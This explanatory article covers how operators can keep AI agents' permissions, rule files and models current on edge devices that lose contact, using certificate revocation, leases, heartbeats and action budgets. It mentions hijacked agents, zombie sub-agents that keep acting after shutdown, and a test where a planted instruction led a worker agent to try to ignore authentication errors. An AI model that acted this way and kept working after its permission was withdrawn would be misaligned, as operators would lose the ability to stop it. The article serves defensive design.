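# Keeping AI constraints current on edge devices that may never reconnect

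## What goes out of date when an AI agent runs on a device nobody can reach?

An AI agent is a program built on an AI model that chooses and carries out actions, such as moving a robot's arm or steering a drone. Many agents run in data centres, where the operator can change what an agent may do by editing a file on a server. Others run on edge devices, which are hardware that runs software where people use it, such as robots, drones, vehicles and appliances. Abdollahi, Maheri and colleagues (2026) observe in *AgenTEE* that designers increasingly run agents on edge devices because this cuts delay and keeps users' data private.

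An agent on an edge device carries its constraints with it. A constraint is anything that limits what the agent may do, such as a permission, a written rule, a safety filter or a trained behaviour. Constraints go out of date when, for example, a regulator closes a stretch of airspace or the maker finds a flaw in a filter. The operator can fix this the same afternoon on a server, but has to wait for a drone that is out of radio range to reconnect, and some devices never do.

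### Agents that run on board

Robots give the clearest current examples. The model card for Google DeepMind's *Gemini Robotics On-Device 2* (2026) describes a model that runs on the robot's own computer and turns camera images, an instruction in words and readings of the robot's posture into the numbers that drive its arms. Only a selected group of testers has it so far. In the announcement, *Gemini Robotics 2 brings whole body intelligence to robots*, Parada (2026) explains that many robots have to work without an internet connection or without network delay. 1X, which makes the home robot NEO, also runs large neural networks on the robot itself.

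SemiAnalysis finds that robot makers are split on whether to run AI models on the robot itself. Figure runs Helix entirely on the robot, while Physical Intelligence runs π0.7 on a separate processor off the robot. Power is one reason to run the model elsewhere. *Offload or Overload* (Pohland, Foukas and colleagues, 2026) measured the computing load of robots that move around and handle objects. The full load did not fit on smaller onboard processors, and larger ones shortened battery life by several hours.

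Stale constraints are a smaller worry for a robot that gets all its decisions from a remote computer, because the operator can correct the remote model and the robot has no model to act with when the link drops. They are a bigger worry for robots that carry their own model or switch between two. In *Disconnected but resilient*, Meyer and Larmanjat (2026) recommend switching from a large Gemini model in the cloud to a smaller Gemma model on the device when the link drops. This keeps the agent working, as intended, but the operator can no longer correct the model that takes over, and nothing guarantees that it has the same trained limits as the large model.

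### The four things that age

Meyer and Larmanjat imagine a drone that is rewarded for the shortest flight time and so might fly straight through a restricted zone. One remedy they propose is an interlock, which is fixed code between the model and the tools it controls that blocks forbidden actions whatever the model proposes. Suppose an operator keeps such a drone in a charging box beside a remote pipeline so it can inspect the pipe, then loses contact with it for a year. Four things the drone relies on will have aged.

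The drone holds permissions, such as permission to fly over a company's land and photograph it. A permission goes out of date when the reason for granting it no longer holds, for example because the company has sold the land or the operator has discovered that an intruder has taken over the agent. The permission stored on the drone does not change when this happens.

The device also holds a rule set, a separate file of constraints that the operator can replace without replacing the model. Here the rule set is the map of restricted zones, with limits on height and speed. The map can become wrong without anyone deciding to withdraw it. If a new airfield opens, for example, the interlock still works correctly but enforces an old map that doesn't include the airfield.

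The model goes out of date as its maker learns more about it. After the device's last contact, someone may discover a trick that makes the agent ignore its instructions, and that trick will keep working on the device. The device also misses improvements. The home-robot company Sunday reports in *ACT-2 Preview* (2026) that a single demonstration taught its model a new way to fold clothes, and it expects each improvement to spread across its fleet. Sunday measured a 99.1 per cent success rate over 785 attempts at folding laundry, but that figure applies to one fixed version of the model. A robot that misses updates will eventually run a version that its maker no longer tests. Some devices also keep learning from their surroundings, a possibility that Huq and Reyes describe in *Agentic Edge AI*, and their models can then become different from any version that anyone has tested.

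The operator signs updates with secret signing keys that it keeps to itself. The drone carries only the matching public keys, which it uses to check who issued an update. These public keys also go out of date, when the operator changes to a new signing key. Problems with them do the most harm, because the drone can only accept a new permission, map or model after checking its signature.

### Signatures, certificates, expiry and revocation

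A digital signature relies on two matching pieces of data called keys. The operator keeps the signing key secret and puts the public key on the drone. To sign a new zone map, the operator's software computes a short fingerprint of the file and combines it with the signing key to produce a signature, which it sends with the file. The drone's software uses the public key to check that the signature matches the file. The check fails if anyone has changed even one digit of the map, and nobody without the signing key has a practical way to make a signature that passes.

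If a drone could only ever accept one key, the operator would have no way to replace it, so most systems add certificates. A certificate is a signed statement that a public key belongs to a particular party, usually with a purpose and an end date. The drone starts from a root of trust, a key or chip that it trusts from the factory. The root key signs a certificate for the operator's everyday key, the everyday key signs the map, and the drone checks each link in turn. The operator can then replace the everyday key by sending a new certificate, without changing the root. Meyer and Larmanjat would also use a hardware root of trust for the agent itself, with a security chip that checks the operating system and the agent's software before the device starts.

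Certificates and permissions can end by expiry or by revocation. The issuer sets the expiry in advance, such as "valid until 30 June" or "valid for 200 flights", and the device holds that limit from the first day. In a revocation, the issuer decides later to end the certificate or permission before it expires. The device must then be notified, typically through a signed list of withdrawn certificates or the answer to a query it sends.

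A valid signature shows who issued a file and that nobody has altered it since, but not that the file is the latest. Last year's map, with last year's signature, still passes the check, so an attacker who kept a copy can load it onto the drone again. The drone also accepts maps from a thief who has copied the signing key, and if the operator changes the key while the drone is out of contact, it rejects maps signed with the new one.

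### How often anyone can reach the device

A robot vacuum cleaner on a home network is usually online. The maker can send it a revocation within hours, and a week without contact is unusual enough to suggest a problem. A ship or farm vehicle is online sometimes, in port or near a mast, so long gaps are normal. Some industrial machines sit on networks that their owners keep apart from the internet. These machines get updates only when a technician brings them on a storage device, and the updates may have changed since someone copied them. Nobody will ever reach some other devices again, such as a robot lost on the seabed or an appliance whose maker has shut down its servers.

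Devices move from one of these classes to another, for example when an owner changes the wifi password and never reconnects the vacuum cleaner, or when a maker goes bankrupt. Usually nobody knows at the time that a device is connecting for the last time. So anything it will need once it is out of reach has to be installed while it is still online.

This problem is more pressing when devices are well engineered to work offline. Huq and Reyes treat the cloud as helpful but not essential, and they require a self-driving vehicle to perceive, predict and act even if its connection drops. This is clearly right for braking, since a car cannot wait for a server. But it also means that losing contact won't stop a device that ought to stop.

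### Why silence is ambiguous

Suppose that on Monday the pipeline drone receives a signed list showing that the operator has revoked nothing, and then the link fails. In one case, the operator still revokes nothing. In the other, the operator revokes the drone's permission on Tuesday, but the message does not reach the drone.

1. In both versions the drone's memory holds the same things: Monday's list, the old permission, the old keys.
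2. In both versions its receiver has picked up nothing since Monday.
3. The software chooses an action from what is in memory and what the receiver and sensors deliver. If these are the same, it has no basis for choosing differently.
4. So a program that keeps flying when nobody has revoked anything will also keep flying after a revocation that went astray. A program that lands in the bad case will land in the harmless one too.

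A more capable model does not escape this, because what is missing is information. The designer can only choose which mistake to risk. A fail-open device carries on when it cannot make a required check, and a fail-closed device stops. (There is a middle course, a degraded mode, in which the agent keeps a reduced set of actions.)

The operator can help somewhat by sending a signed and dated "nothing revoked" message every day, because a missing message then shows that something is wrong. But it doesn't show whether a storm interrupted the connection or somebody deliberately blocked a revocation.

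Anyone holding the device can easily block a message. A person who wants the drone to keep an old permission can unplug the antenna without breaking any cryptography. Abdollahi and colleagues assume that a malicious user may control the hardware, and their system puts the agent, the model and outside applications into separate protected compartments, which adds less than 5.15 per cent to running time. This protects the instructions and the model's weights, the numbers set by training, but it cannot ensure that a message arrives.

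An operator who sends a revocation and gets no reply also does not know whether the drone has landed, lost its transmitter or never received the order.

Meyer and Larmanjat are more hopeful, writing that credentials "can be revoked instantly". They also want operators to be able to patch or halt rogue agents even in disconnected environments, though they do not explain how. Their example of instant revocation is an agent that tries to export raw video when it should send only anonymised findings. This is plausible where a service at the other end checks the agent's credential, because the service can reject the request. But a drone controls its own propellers without going through an outside service, so once the link is down, any check on them has to happen on board.

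The drone can therefore rely only on what it already holds or can sense. It can hold an expiry date for a permission, provided that its clock survives a flat battery and nobody can set it back. (A lease, which ends unless somebody renews it, builds on this.) It can hold a counter, which needs no clock but measures use rather than time, so a drone that sits in its box for a year uses none of its 200 flights. It can also respond to a local observation, such as aircraft landing where the map shows an empty field. Only observation gets around step 3, because the sensors then deliver different data in the two cases. However, it works only for changes that sensors can detect, which excludes changes such as the end of a contract.

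### Why it matters where a constraint sits

Even a device that somebody can reach may have a very slow connection. At 9,600 bits per second, a 50-kilobyte rule file (400,000 bits) takes about 42 seconds to send, and an illustrative 4-gigabyte model (32 billion bits) takes about 39 days. The robot's own memory limits the size of a model on board. NVIDIA trained its Cosmos 3 Edge model further for robot control, and the result fits in the memory of Jetson Thor, a computer on the robot. The table adds two other sizes and a link that opens for only ten minutes a day. It leaves out transmission errors, which would make every transfer take longer.

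| What the operator sends | Size | Link always open | Link open ten minutes a day |
|---|---|---|---|
| Notice that a permission has ended | 300 bytes | a quarter of a second | first contact |
| Rule file | 50 kilobytes | 42 seconds | first contact |
| Partial change to the model | 20 megabytes | 4.6 hours | 28 days |
| Whole model | 4 gigabytes | 39 days | 15 years |

If the ban on flying over a certain village is a line in the rule file, the operator can change it during one short contact. If the ban exists only as trained behaviour, the operator may have to send a new model, which will be 39 days old when it arrives. If the operator has set a maximum age of thirty days, the longest the drone may rely on a copy without a fresh one, the new model will already be too old to use. A partial update is much smaller, but it works only if the drone has the exact version it was made for. For a machine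 that a technician visits, size hardly matters, since 4 gigabytes fit on a memory stick, and how current the machine's copy is depends on the time between visits.

Limits on zones, heights and speeds fit easily into a small file, but a rule such as "Do not hand the child anything dangerous" requires a model, because the robot has to judge what is dangerous and who is a child. Google DeepMind's advice for its on-device model reflects this division. The company recommends a separate reasoning model for high-level safety judgements, simpler controllers to avoid collisions and manage force, and safety mechanisms in the hardware.

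The controllers and the hardware mechanisms can work without a network, but Google offers the reasoning model, Gemini Robotics ER 2, through two hosted services, Google AI Studio and its enterprise agent platform. Parada describes this model as able to refuse unsafe actions and to bring the robot to a safe stop when a person comes too close. A year earlier, Parada (2025), in *Gemini Robotics On-Device brings AI to local robotic devices*, recommended the first on-device version for places with "intermittent or zero connectivity", while semantic and content safety ran through the Live API, Google's interface to its hosted models. A robot that uses the hosted model for these judgements loses them when the connection drops, but can still move its arms. A builder who wants to keep the judgements has to put a reasoning model on board as well, which adds a second large model that will go out of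 date.

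## What did the web learn from revoking certificates?

Web browsers face a version of the pipeline drone's problem, though with far better connections. When somebody opens a secure website, the site sends the browser a certificate for the site's public key, signed by an organisation called a certificate authority. A thief who copies the site's secret key can pose as the site until the certificate expires. The owner can ask the authority to revoke the certificate, but revocation protects users only once their browsers have received notice of it.

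### Lists and status checks

The oldest way to inform browsers is a revocation list. Each authority publishes a signed file with the serial numbers of the unexpired certificates it has revoked, the file's date and the date by which the next file will appear. The browser downloads the file, checks the signature and dates, and looks for the serial number of the website's certificate. *Revocation of X.509 certificates* (2026), from the Asia-Pacific internet registry APNIC, gives an example from Let's Encrypt, the authority that issues the most certificates. The list contains 1,562 serial numbers and runs from 22 April to 1 May, so a browser that stored it on the first day could miss a new revocation for nine days.

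Revocation lists can require a large download to check one certificate, and certificate authorities pay for the bandwidth. *An End-to-End Measurement of Certificate Revocation in the Web's PKI* (Liu, Tome and colleagues, 2015) found that the median certificate had a list of 51 kilobytes, but the largest lists reached 76 megabytes. *Clubcards for the WebPKI* (Schanck, 2025) cites an estimate that revocations after one software flaw in 2014 added $400,000 to one authority's monthly bandwidth bill.

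The Online Certificate Status Protocol (OCSP), a standard since 1999, replaces the list with a query about a single certificate. The browser sends the authority the certificate's serial number and receives a signed answer of good, revoked or unknown. The answer is tiny, but the browser has to contact another computer while the user waits for the page to load. Adam Langley, who worked on Google's Chrome browser, put the median delay at about 300 milliseconds and the mean at nearly a second in ImperialViolet's *Revocation checking and Chrome's CRL* (2012). Each query also reveals to the authority which site the user is opening.

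Answers from the Online Certificate Status Protocol (OCSP) may be out of date, because certificate authorities prepare them in advance and browsers may store them. In *The Slow Death of OCSP*, Ristić (2025) surveyed several popular authorities and found that their answers all stayed valid for about seven days.

### When the check gets no answer

Most browsers accepted the certificate if the status check got no answer. Engineers call this soft-fail, the web's version of fail-open. Langley tested it for *Revocation doesn't work* (ImperialViolet, 2011) with a small program that relayed a browser's secure connections but answered every revocation check with an error. Internet Explorer 8 showed no sign of the error. Firefox 3.6 removed only the special mark it gave higher-grade certificates, and Chrome 12 showed a warning that Langley expected most people to ignore.

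To use a stolen key, a thief must first intercept the visitor's traffic, for example by running a fake wifi access point. The thief can then usually block the status check too. Langley compared the check to "a seat-belt that snaps when you crash" because it works on ordinary days but fails during the attack it was meant to stop.

The obvious remedy is hard-fail, where the browser refuses the certificate unless it gets an answer. *No, don't enable revocation checking* (Langley, ImperialViolet, 2014) explains why browser makers rejected this. Status servers are sometimes unreachable for innocent reasons, and each failure would look to users like a broken website. Hotel wifi networks, for example, often have a secure login page but block everything else until the guest logs in, including the status check for the login page. An attacker who overwhelmed one authority's status servers would also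 make every site that depended on them unreachable.

Liu and colleagues still favoured hard-fail. They argued that it would warn users of real risks and pressure unreliable authorities, and that ordinary content-delivery networks could absorb attacks on the status servers. But a browser maker that acted alone would have refused pages its competitors opened. When Liu and colleagues tested 30 combinations of browser and operating system, no mobile browser checked revocation at all. Every browser except Internet Explorer accepted a site's certificate when it could not get the revocation information.

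### Stapled answers and the end of OCSP

With stapling, the website's server periodically collects a signed status answer from the authority and attaches it to the certificate, so the visitor's browser needs no extra connection and reveals nothing to the authority. But someone who has stolen the site's key can leave the answer out, and a soft-fail browser will still connect.

Must-Staple was meant to close this gap. It is an instruction in a certificate that tells browsers to reject the certificate unless a fresh revocation answer is attached, so a site's owner can choose hard-fail for that site alone. Of the major browsers, only Firefox supported it. *Ending OCSP Support in 2025*, from ISRG, the non-profit that runs Let's Encrypt, explains that popular web servers also handled stapling in ways that risked taking sites offline. Even with Must-Staple, revocation could take effect late, because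 a thief could save a "good" answer from before the revocation and attach it until it expired.

Let's Encrypt turned off its OCSP service on 6 August 2025. In *OCSP Service Has Reached End of Life*, Aas gives privacy as the main reason. A certificate authority could accidentally keep records of who visits which site, or a government could compel it to collect them. Aas also wanted simpler infrastructure. At its peak in 2025 the service received about 340 billion requests a month, and Ristić puts the load at about twelve billion a day. According to figures the security writer Scott Helme obtained from Let's Encrypt, a content delivery network answered most requests from stored copies, but 11 billion a week still reached Let's Encrypt's own servers.

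The shutdown itself relied on expiry. Let's Encrypt stopped putting OCSP addresses in new certificates on 7 May (Let's Encrypt, *Removing OCSP URLs from Certificates*, 2025), and its certificates lasted 90 days. By 6 August every certificate that pointed to the OCSP service had expired, so Let's Encrypt did not have to contact any owners to withdraw them.

Let's Encrypt now publishes revocations only as lists. The CA/Browser Forum, where certificate authorities and browser makers agree on the rules, had already made OCSP optional and lists compulsory in *Ballot SC063v4* (2023). An authority must publish a new list within 24 hours of recording a revocation.

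### Lists sent in advance

Browser makers now collect the certificate authorities' lists of revoked certificates and send a condensed version to every browser before anyone visits a site. Chrome began doing this in 2012 with its CRLSets. An attacker can no longer succeed by blocking a single request during the attack, as with a status check. According to ImperialViolet, the attacker has to keep blocking updates from the moment of revocation, which is hard when the target moves between networks.

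CRLSets include only some revocations. Liu and colleagues found 0.35 per cent of revocations in them in 2015, and Mozilla's *CRLite* puts the more recent share at about 1 per cent, or 35,000 out of four million. Google had hoped to select the important revocations, but about half of all revocations have no stated reason.

Larisch, Choffnes and colleagues, in *CRLite*, proposed sending every revocation to every browser. Mozilla, which makes Firefox, built this system and later replaced its data format with a smaller one called a Clubcard. A Clubcard is small because Mozilla can find nearly all web certificates in public logs, so the file only has to give correct answers for a known set. On 31 October 2024 that set held 903 million certificates, of which authorities had revoked 8.7 million. Schanck describes two stages:

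1. The browser runs a calculation on the certificate's issuer and serial number, using a table in the file. Every revoked certificate passes this test. At the setting that suits these numbers, a good certificate also passes by chance about once in 64 times, which makes about 14 million false alarms.
2. Mozilla knows in advance which certificates will cause false alarms. A second table holds roughly one bit for each certificate that passed the first stage, and this bit separates the revoked ones from the rest.

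The first stage uses about six bits per revoked certificate, so the two tables together would total a little over 9 megabytes. Schanck reduced this to 7.0 megabytes by treating each issuer separately, since some revoke a much larger share of their certificates than others.

Mozilla has used this system for all desktop Firefox users since version 137. Each user downloads about 300 kilobytes a day on average, as a 4-megabyte full copy every 45 days and smaller updates every 12 hours. In earlier tests on a preview version of Firefox, the system handled 93 per cent of revocation checks. Most of the rest involved certificates missing from the downloaded files, and 2 per cent came from users who had not downloaded any files.

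Operators can use less bandwidth if they accept a longer delay in receiving revocations. The table shows Schanck's estimates and how long each amount of data would take to transfer over the drone's 9,600-bit-per-second link. In the estimates, browsers also fetch full copies less often as the delay grows.

| Time between updates | Average download per day | Time on the drone's link |
|---|---|---|
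| 6 hours | 493 kilobytes | 6.8 minutes a day |
| 12 hours | 279 kilobytes | 3.9 minutes a day |
| 24 hours | 193 kilobytes | 2.7 minutes a day |
| 48 hours | 150 kilobytes | 2.1 minutes a day |

Helme doubted that CRLite would suit anything weaker than desktop computers and powerful phones, but was describing the older, larger format. Mozilla hopes to extend CRLite to more constrained devices. Based on these figures, even the drone could download it over its slow link, as long as the link is up for a few minutes each day.

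If the updates stop, errors in the stored file are hard to notice. A browser with an old Clubcard can detect that it has no information about certificates issued since the last update. But if an authority revokes an older certificate after that update, the browser still finds it listed as "not revoked", with no sign that the result is out of date.

### Certificates that last six days

All these methods depend on somebody deciding to revoke a certificate. In April 2014 the public learned of Heartbleed, a flaw in the widely used OpenSSL software that let attackers read a server's memory, possibly including its secret key, without leaving a trace in the logs. Every owner of an affected server should have replaced the certificate and revoked the old one. Zhang, Choffnes and colleagues compared regular scans of the internet with the certificate authorities' revocation lists for the million most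 popular sites in *Analysis of SSL Certificate Reissues and Revocations in the Wake of Heartbleed*.

Three weeks after the announcement, owners had not replaced 73 per cent of the vulnerable certificates and had not revoked 87 per cent. When they did replace a certificate, they left the old one unrevoked in 60 per cent of cases. Authorities had updated more than 95 per cent of the revocation lists within the previous day, so the lists were not the cause of the delay. Even perfect delivery of those lists would have protected visitors from only about one in eight of the vulnerable certificates, because the rest had not been revoked.

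Expiry needs no such decision. Langley argued in 2011 that certificates should last only a few days, so that an owner who wanted to revoke one could "just stop renewing it". The CA/Browser Forum's 2023 ballot allowed short-lived certificates that authorities do not have to revoke. These could last up to ten days, a limit cut to seven from 15 March 2026. The ten-day limit matched the longest time that a browser could already rely on a stored revocation list or status answer, so letting these certificates expire instead of revoking them reduced security little.

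Let's Encrypt made short-lived certificates available to everyone on 15 January 2026. They last 160 hours, just over six days (McPherrin, 2026, *6-day and IP Address Certificates are Generally Available*). Site owners have to request them, and Let's Encrypt has no plan to make them the default because many owners have not fully automated renewal. The lifetime of its default certificates will fall from 90 days to 45 over the next few years. Google Trust Services also offers short-lived certificates (Help Net Security, *Let's Encrypt rolls out 6-day and IP-based certificates*).

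The industry-wide maximum lifetime for certificates is falling too. It was 398 days until March 2026. CA/Browser Forum's *Latest Baseline Requirements* set it at 200 days from 15 March 2026, 100 days from 15 March 2027 and 47 days from 15 March 2029. A July proposal to the CA/Browser Forum (2026) confirms that the limits are falling on this schedule. CA/Browser Forum's *Ballot SC081v3* (2025) records that 25 certificate issuers voted for the timetable and five abstained. Apple, Google, Microsoft and Mozilla also voted for it.

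When a browser cannot check revocation, a shorter certificate lifetime limits how long a thief can use a stolen key. Suppose a thief copies a site's key just after the authority issues the certificate, and the owner notices at once and switches to a new key. The thief can still pose as the site for up to 2,160 hours with a 90-day certificate, but only 160 hours with a six-day one. If the theft happens at a random point in the certificate's life, the average exposure is 1,080 hours for the 90-day certificate and 80 hours for the six-day one.

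This assumes that the owner notices the theft. Servers can renew a certificate without changing the key, and certificates are public, so a thief who holds the stolen key can use each renewed certificate too. The 160 hours then start from the last renewal before the owner finds out and changes the key. A thief who has taken over the site can also obtain new certificates for a different key.

APNIC objects that attackers now do their damage in minutes or hours, so a certificate lifetime of 45 days or even seven is much too long. That is true of the first theft of data, since a short lifetime only limits how long the thief can keep using the key. A short lifetime also helps when there is no attacker, such as when a domain name has a new owner, because a certificate describes the facts on the day it was issued and becomes less reliable over time.

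### How much of this works for an AI agent

Much of it works when the agent has to get past an outside system that is online, as in Meyer and Larmanjat's example. A delivery robot might present its certificate to an office building's door. If the door is online, it can keep a current revocation list and stay locked when the robot's certificate is on it, even if the robot hasn't received the revocation.

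Some of the web's difficulties would be much smaller here. A list of 1,000 revoked robots, with serial numbers as long as those Let's Encrypt uses, would be about 18 kilobytes and take 15 seconds to send over the drone's link. Privacy matters less when the operator already knows where its robots go. Ristić suggests that OCSP could survive in private environments where one party controls both ends, perhaps even with strict checks. A warehouse fleet is one such environment, and a failed status server there would stop only the operator's own robots.

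Stapling might also suit machines better than it suited the web. A door with no network connection could accept a robot that carries a signed certificate status from that morning. The door would need only the authority's public key and a working clock, but the robot would have to go online that morning to get the status.

Soft-fail still helps when the attacker cannot control the network. ImperialViolet gives the example of a signed program that arrives by email, where the sender usually cannot block the recipient's revocation check. A robot that receives a signed rule file on a memory stick has similar protection while it is online, but loses it if the attacker can also unplug its antenna.

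None of this helps the pipeline drone when it checks its own permission out of radio range. No updates can reach it there, so an attacker doesn't have to block them.

Short lifetimes have the same problem. A website has to be online to receive visitors, so it can nearly always reach the authority to renew. A server that renews its six-day certificate halfway through, after 80 hours, can lose contact with the authority for another 80 hours before the certificate expires. Langley accepted this limit in 2011, when he wrote that an authority could be down for six hours without harm but that an outage of days would be a problem. The drone may normally go months without contact.

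If the operator wants the drone to keep flying through a year without contact, its permission has to last at least a year. That is about 55 times the life of a six-day certificate, and a thief or a hijacked agent could use the permission for the whole year. With a six-day permission, the drone would stop within a week of losing contact, even if nobody wanted to withdraw its permission. An operator who grants permissions as leases still has to choose between allowing longer misuse and stopping the drone unnecessarily, and the longer the drone is out of contact, the worse at least one of these problems will be.

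## How can an agent's permission end without a message?

A lease applies the idea behind six-day certificates to any permission. The issuer grants the permission for a short term and keeps renewing it, and can withdraw it just by not renewing it.

### Leases on shared files

Gray and Cheriton (1989), in *Leases*, proposed the method for workstations that share a file server. Each workstation keeps copies of the files it uses most, because a local copy is faster to read. The copies go out of date when somebody changes the original. The server could notify every workstation of the change, but a disconnected one would miss the notice. The workstations could instead check with the server before every use, but that is slow.

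A lease is the server's promise that nobody will change a file for a fixed term unless the workstation agrees. Gray and Cheriton give the example of a typesetting program with a ten-second lease:

1. The workstation fetches the program and receives the lease with it.
2. Five seconds later somebody runs the program again, and the workstation uses its own copy without asking.
3. Once the ten seconds are over, the workstation has to check with the server before the next use.
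4. If an administrator installs a new version during the lease, the server asks the workstation to agree. If it gets no answer, it waits for the lease to expire and then installs the new version.

In step 4, the end of the term establishes that the unreachable workstation has stopped using the old copy, even though the server has received no message from it. The operator of the pipeline drone can get the same assurance by no longer renewing a seven-day lease. As long as the drone's software obeys the lease, its permission will have ended a week later, whether or not anyone has heard from it.

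The file server also postpones the change until every lease has run out, so no workstation uses an outdated copy. An operator can sometimes do this too, for example by selling land only after the drone's lease to fly over it has ended. But an operator can't postpone an intruder's takeover of the agent, and the intruder keeps the permission until the lease ends, even if the operator discovers the takeover sooner.

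Short leases can add little to a server's load. Gray and Cheriton recorded one workstation's file traffic while it compiled software, and estimated from it that ten-second leases would keep the server's load within 5 per cent of what it would be with leases that never ended. However, the estimate was for workstations that could renew a lease in milliseconds.

### How long a withdrawn permission can last

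Suppose the operator renews a drone's lease of length L and decides a moment later to withdraw the permission. This is the worst case, because almost the whole term is still to run. The limit depends on how the operator has written the lease:

- **End date.** The drone stops when its own clock reaches the date. If the clock is slow by at most ε, the drone stops at most ε late, so the permission survives the decision by no more than L + ε.
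- **Duration.** The drone starts counting when the lease arrives, which takes a time d. If its clock loses at most a fraction ρ of each second, the count takes up to L / (1 − ρ). The limit is d + L / (1 − ρ).

Gray and Cheriton remove the extra terms by making the leaseholder, a workstation, stop early. It subtracts the delivery time and an allowance for clock error from the length of its lease. If delivery takes 0.1 seconds and the clock allowance is 0.4 seconds (illustrative figures), a ten-second lease gives 9.5 seconds of use.

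Clock errors are dangerous only when the device's clock is slow or the server's is fast, because the device can then keep acting after the lease has expired by the server's clock. The opposite errors just cause unnecessary renewals. The clocks don't have to agree on the date if the lease gives a duration and there is a known limit on how fast they drift.

Ordinary clock drift hardly matters for long leases. *Heartbeat-Bound Hierarchical Credentials* (Deochake, 2026) puts the drift of a common quartz clock at 20 parts per million, or 1.7 seconds a day. That adds 24 seconds to a fourteen-day lease and about ten and a half minutes to a one-year lease. So the length of the lease determines nearly all of the delay, unless somebody sets the clock back.

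### Leases that last forty seconds

Deochake proposes a very short lease for agents that create other agents. In Deochake's example, a coding assistant starts 50 sub-agents and gives each a one-hour access token under OAuth 2.0, a common standard for letting programs use online services. The assistant begins to write insecure code and the operator shuts it down, but the sub-agents, which Deochake calls zombie agents, keep publishing changes until their tokens expire.

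The remedy is a heartbeat, a small signed message which shows that the parent agent is still running. With the recommended settings it works like this:

1. The parent creates a key for each child and issues a credential that names the child and the parent's heartbeat key. The services that the children will use store the public half of the heartbeat key.
2. Every ten seconds the parent signs the number of the current ten-second period and sends it to the children.
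3. When a child wants to use a service, the service sends it a random number. The child signs this number together with its latest heartbeat and sends both back.
4. The service compares the heartbeat's period with its own clock and refuses the request if the heartbeat is more than three periods old. It also checks both signatures and that the child belongs to this parent.

When the operator stops the parent, the heartbeats stop and every child loses access within 40 seconds, plus any clock error. The permitted age of a heartbeat accounts for 30 of those seconds. The other 10 are added because a heartbeat shows only which ten-second period it comes from.

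This works only if each service stored the parent's public key before its own connection failed, the clocks roughly agree, and nobody copies the parent's secret heartbeat key, which Deochake would keep in a secure chip. A thief with that key could produce heartbeats indefinitely, and only a message to the services would then end the agent's permission.

Deochake tested the system on a single workstation. A child agent lost access after 39.2 seconds, within the 40-second limit. In one test with two-second heartbeats, an agent two levels below the parent kept access for 8.16 seconds against a limit of 8, so real software can exceed the limit slightly. Deochake reports a 90-fold improvement over OAuth, but this compares the 40-second limit with a one-hour token. Compared with a five-minute certificate, the improvement is 7.5-fold.

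Other tests used agents running on the language model GPT-4o-mini. After Deochake stopped the parent of five workers, workers with OAuth tokens made another 175 tool calls during the 44.7 seconds of observation, and their tokens were still valid for almost an hour. Workers that needed heartbeats made 48 calls in 11.9 seconds and then stopped. Both groups made about four calls a second, so the workers with heartbeats made fewer calls because they stopped sooner, not because the heartbeats slowed them down.

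Deochake also planted an instruction telling a worker to ignore authentication errors and continue. With only input and output filters for protection, the worker made 20 more successful calls. With heartbeats, it still tried to continue, but all 10 attempts failed because the service did the checking and did not depend on the worker's obedience.

A break of about 40 seconds in the heartbeats also stops every legitimate agent, which Deochake concedes is unacceptable for critical work. Scattered losses do much less harm. In a simulation where the network lost a tenth of all heartbeats, services wrongly refused only 0.15 per cent of requests.

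In what Deochake calls offline revocation, the service can be offline, but the agent still has to hear from its parent. If the parent runs on the operator's server, the pipeline drone loses its access within about 40 seconds of leaving radio range. If the parent runs on the drone, it keeps sending heartbeats after the operator has withdrawn the permission.

The parent can also sign heartbeats in advance for a planned disconnection. Thirty days of heartbeats would be 259,200 messages, or about 44 megabytes, and would take ten hours to send over the drone's 9,600-bit-per-second link. The permission would then last for up to thirty days, as it would with a single thirty-day lease of a few hundred bytes. Deochake advises signing at most a few minutes' worth.

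### Counting actions instead of days

An intruder can do little by hand during a sixty-second lease, but a program can do thousands of things in that time. *The Bureaucracy of Speed* (Parakhin, 2026) therefore compares revocation to a problem in processor design. Each core keeps its own copy of shared data, and when one core changes the data, the other copies become stale. Similarly, an agent's stored permission is a copy that becomes stale when the original is revoked.

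Parakhin compares four ways to deal with the stale copy. In the formulas, v is the number of actions the agent takes per tick, the simulation's unit of time.

- **Immediate notice:** the authority contacts every agent and waits for confirmation. The agent can take v × (network delay) more actions.
- **Regular checks:** the agent asks at intervals whether its permission still holds. It can take v × (network delay + interval) more actions.
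- **Lease:** the agent can take v × (length of the lease) more actions.
- **Action budget:** the agent may act n times and must then ask for a new permission. It can take at most n more actions.

If an agent has used k of the n actions in its budget when the authority withdraws permission, it has n − k left. When these are gone, it asks for more, and the authority refuses. This limit holds at any speed, because a faster agent only uses up its remaining actions sooner.

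Parakhin simulated three situations ten times each. In the first, a sales program took 100 actions per tick. In the second, ten payment agents acted at random and much more slowly. In the third, five agents suddenly became more active, and a monitor that noticed the change withdrew their permissions.

| Average unauthorised actions | Sales program | Payment agents | Sudden activity |
|---|---|---|---|
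| Immediate notice | 500 | 14.9 | 108 |
| Regular checks | 2,400 | 35.3 | 10.8 |
| Lease | 6,000 | 29.9 | 2,951 |
| Action budget | 50 | 32.3 | 16 |

The settings explain much of the action budget's large apparent advantage over a lease in the first and third columns. The sales scenario had no randomness, so its results only reproduce the formulas. (The figure for regular checks fits its formula only with a network delay of one tick, but the scenario specifies five.) In the third scenario, the lease lasted 3,000 ticks and the simulation only 300, so no lease could expire. The payment agents act at a pace closer to a physical robot's, and for them the budget did slightly worse than the lease.

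The case for budgets is strongest for fast software. Parakhin recommends them for agents that take more than about ten actions a second. *Identity Management for Agentic AI* (South, 2025), a white paper for the OpenID Foundation, which develops standards for online identity, had already suggested limiting the number of operations. South argues that expiry by time works poorly for fast agents, and that a cap on operations limits the damage even when a revocation arrives late.

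A budget limits how many actions an intruder can take but not how harmful they are. Parakhin concedes that an intruder could save the remaining actions for the worst possible use, and a single drone flight may be enough to do serious harm. A count also does not run down while the drone sits in its box, so an operator might grant thirty days or twenty flights, whichever ends first. A hijacked drone that flies three times a day would run out of flights on the seventh day, and one left in its box would lose its permission after thirty days.

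Smaller budgets need more frequent renewals. Parakhin estimates that renewal adds 2 per cent to the work with a budget of 50 actions and 10 per cent with a budget of 10. This slightly delays an agent in contact, but a drone out of contact cannot renew its budget and stops when it runs out.

### Permissions that agents pass on

An agent may give part of its permission to another. For instance, the drone might let a ground robot enter one section of the pipeline site. Some kinds of digital permission, such as Macaroons and Biscuits, let the holder make a more restricted copy without contacting the issuer. This suits a site without a network, but if the operator then withdraws the drone's permission, the ground robot receives no notice. South calls revocation in such systems "largely unsolved".

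Time limits can solve part of the problem. *A Five-Plane Reference Architecture for Runtime Governance of Production AI Agents* (Tallam, 2026) requires every permission to have a finite duration. An agent that passes a permission on can shorten its duration but not lengthen it. Long-lasting authority therefore requires repeated renewals.

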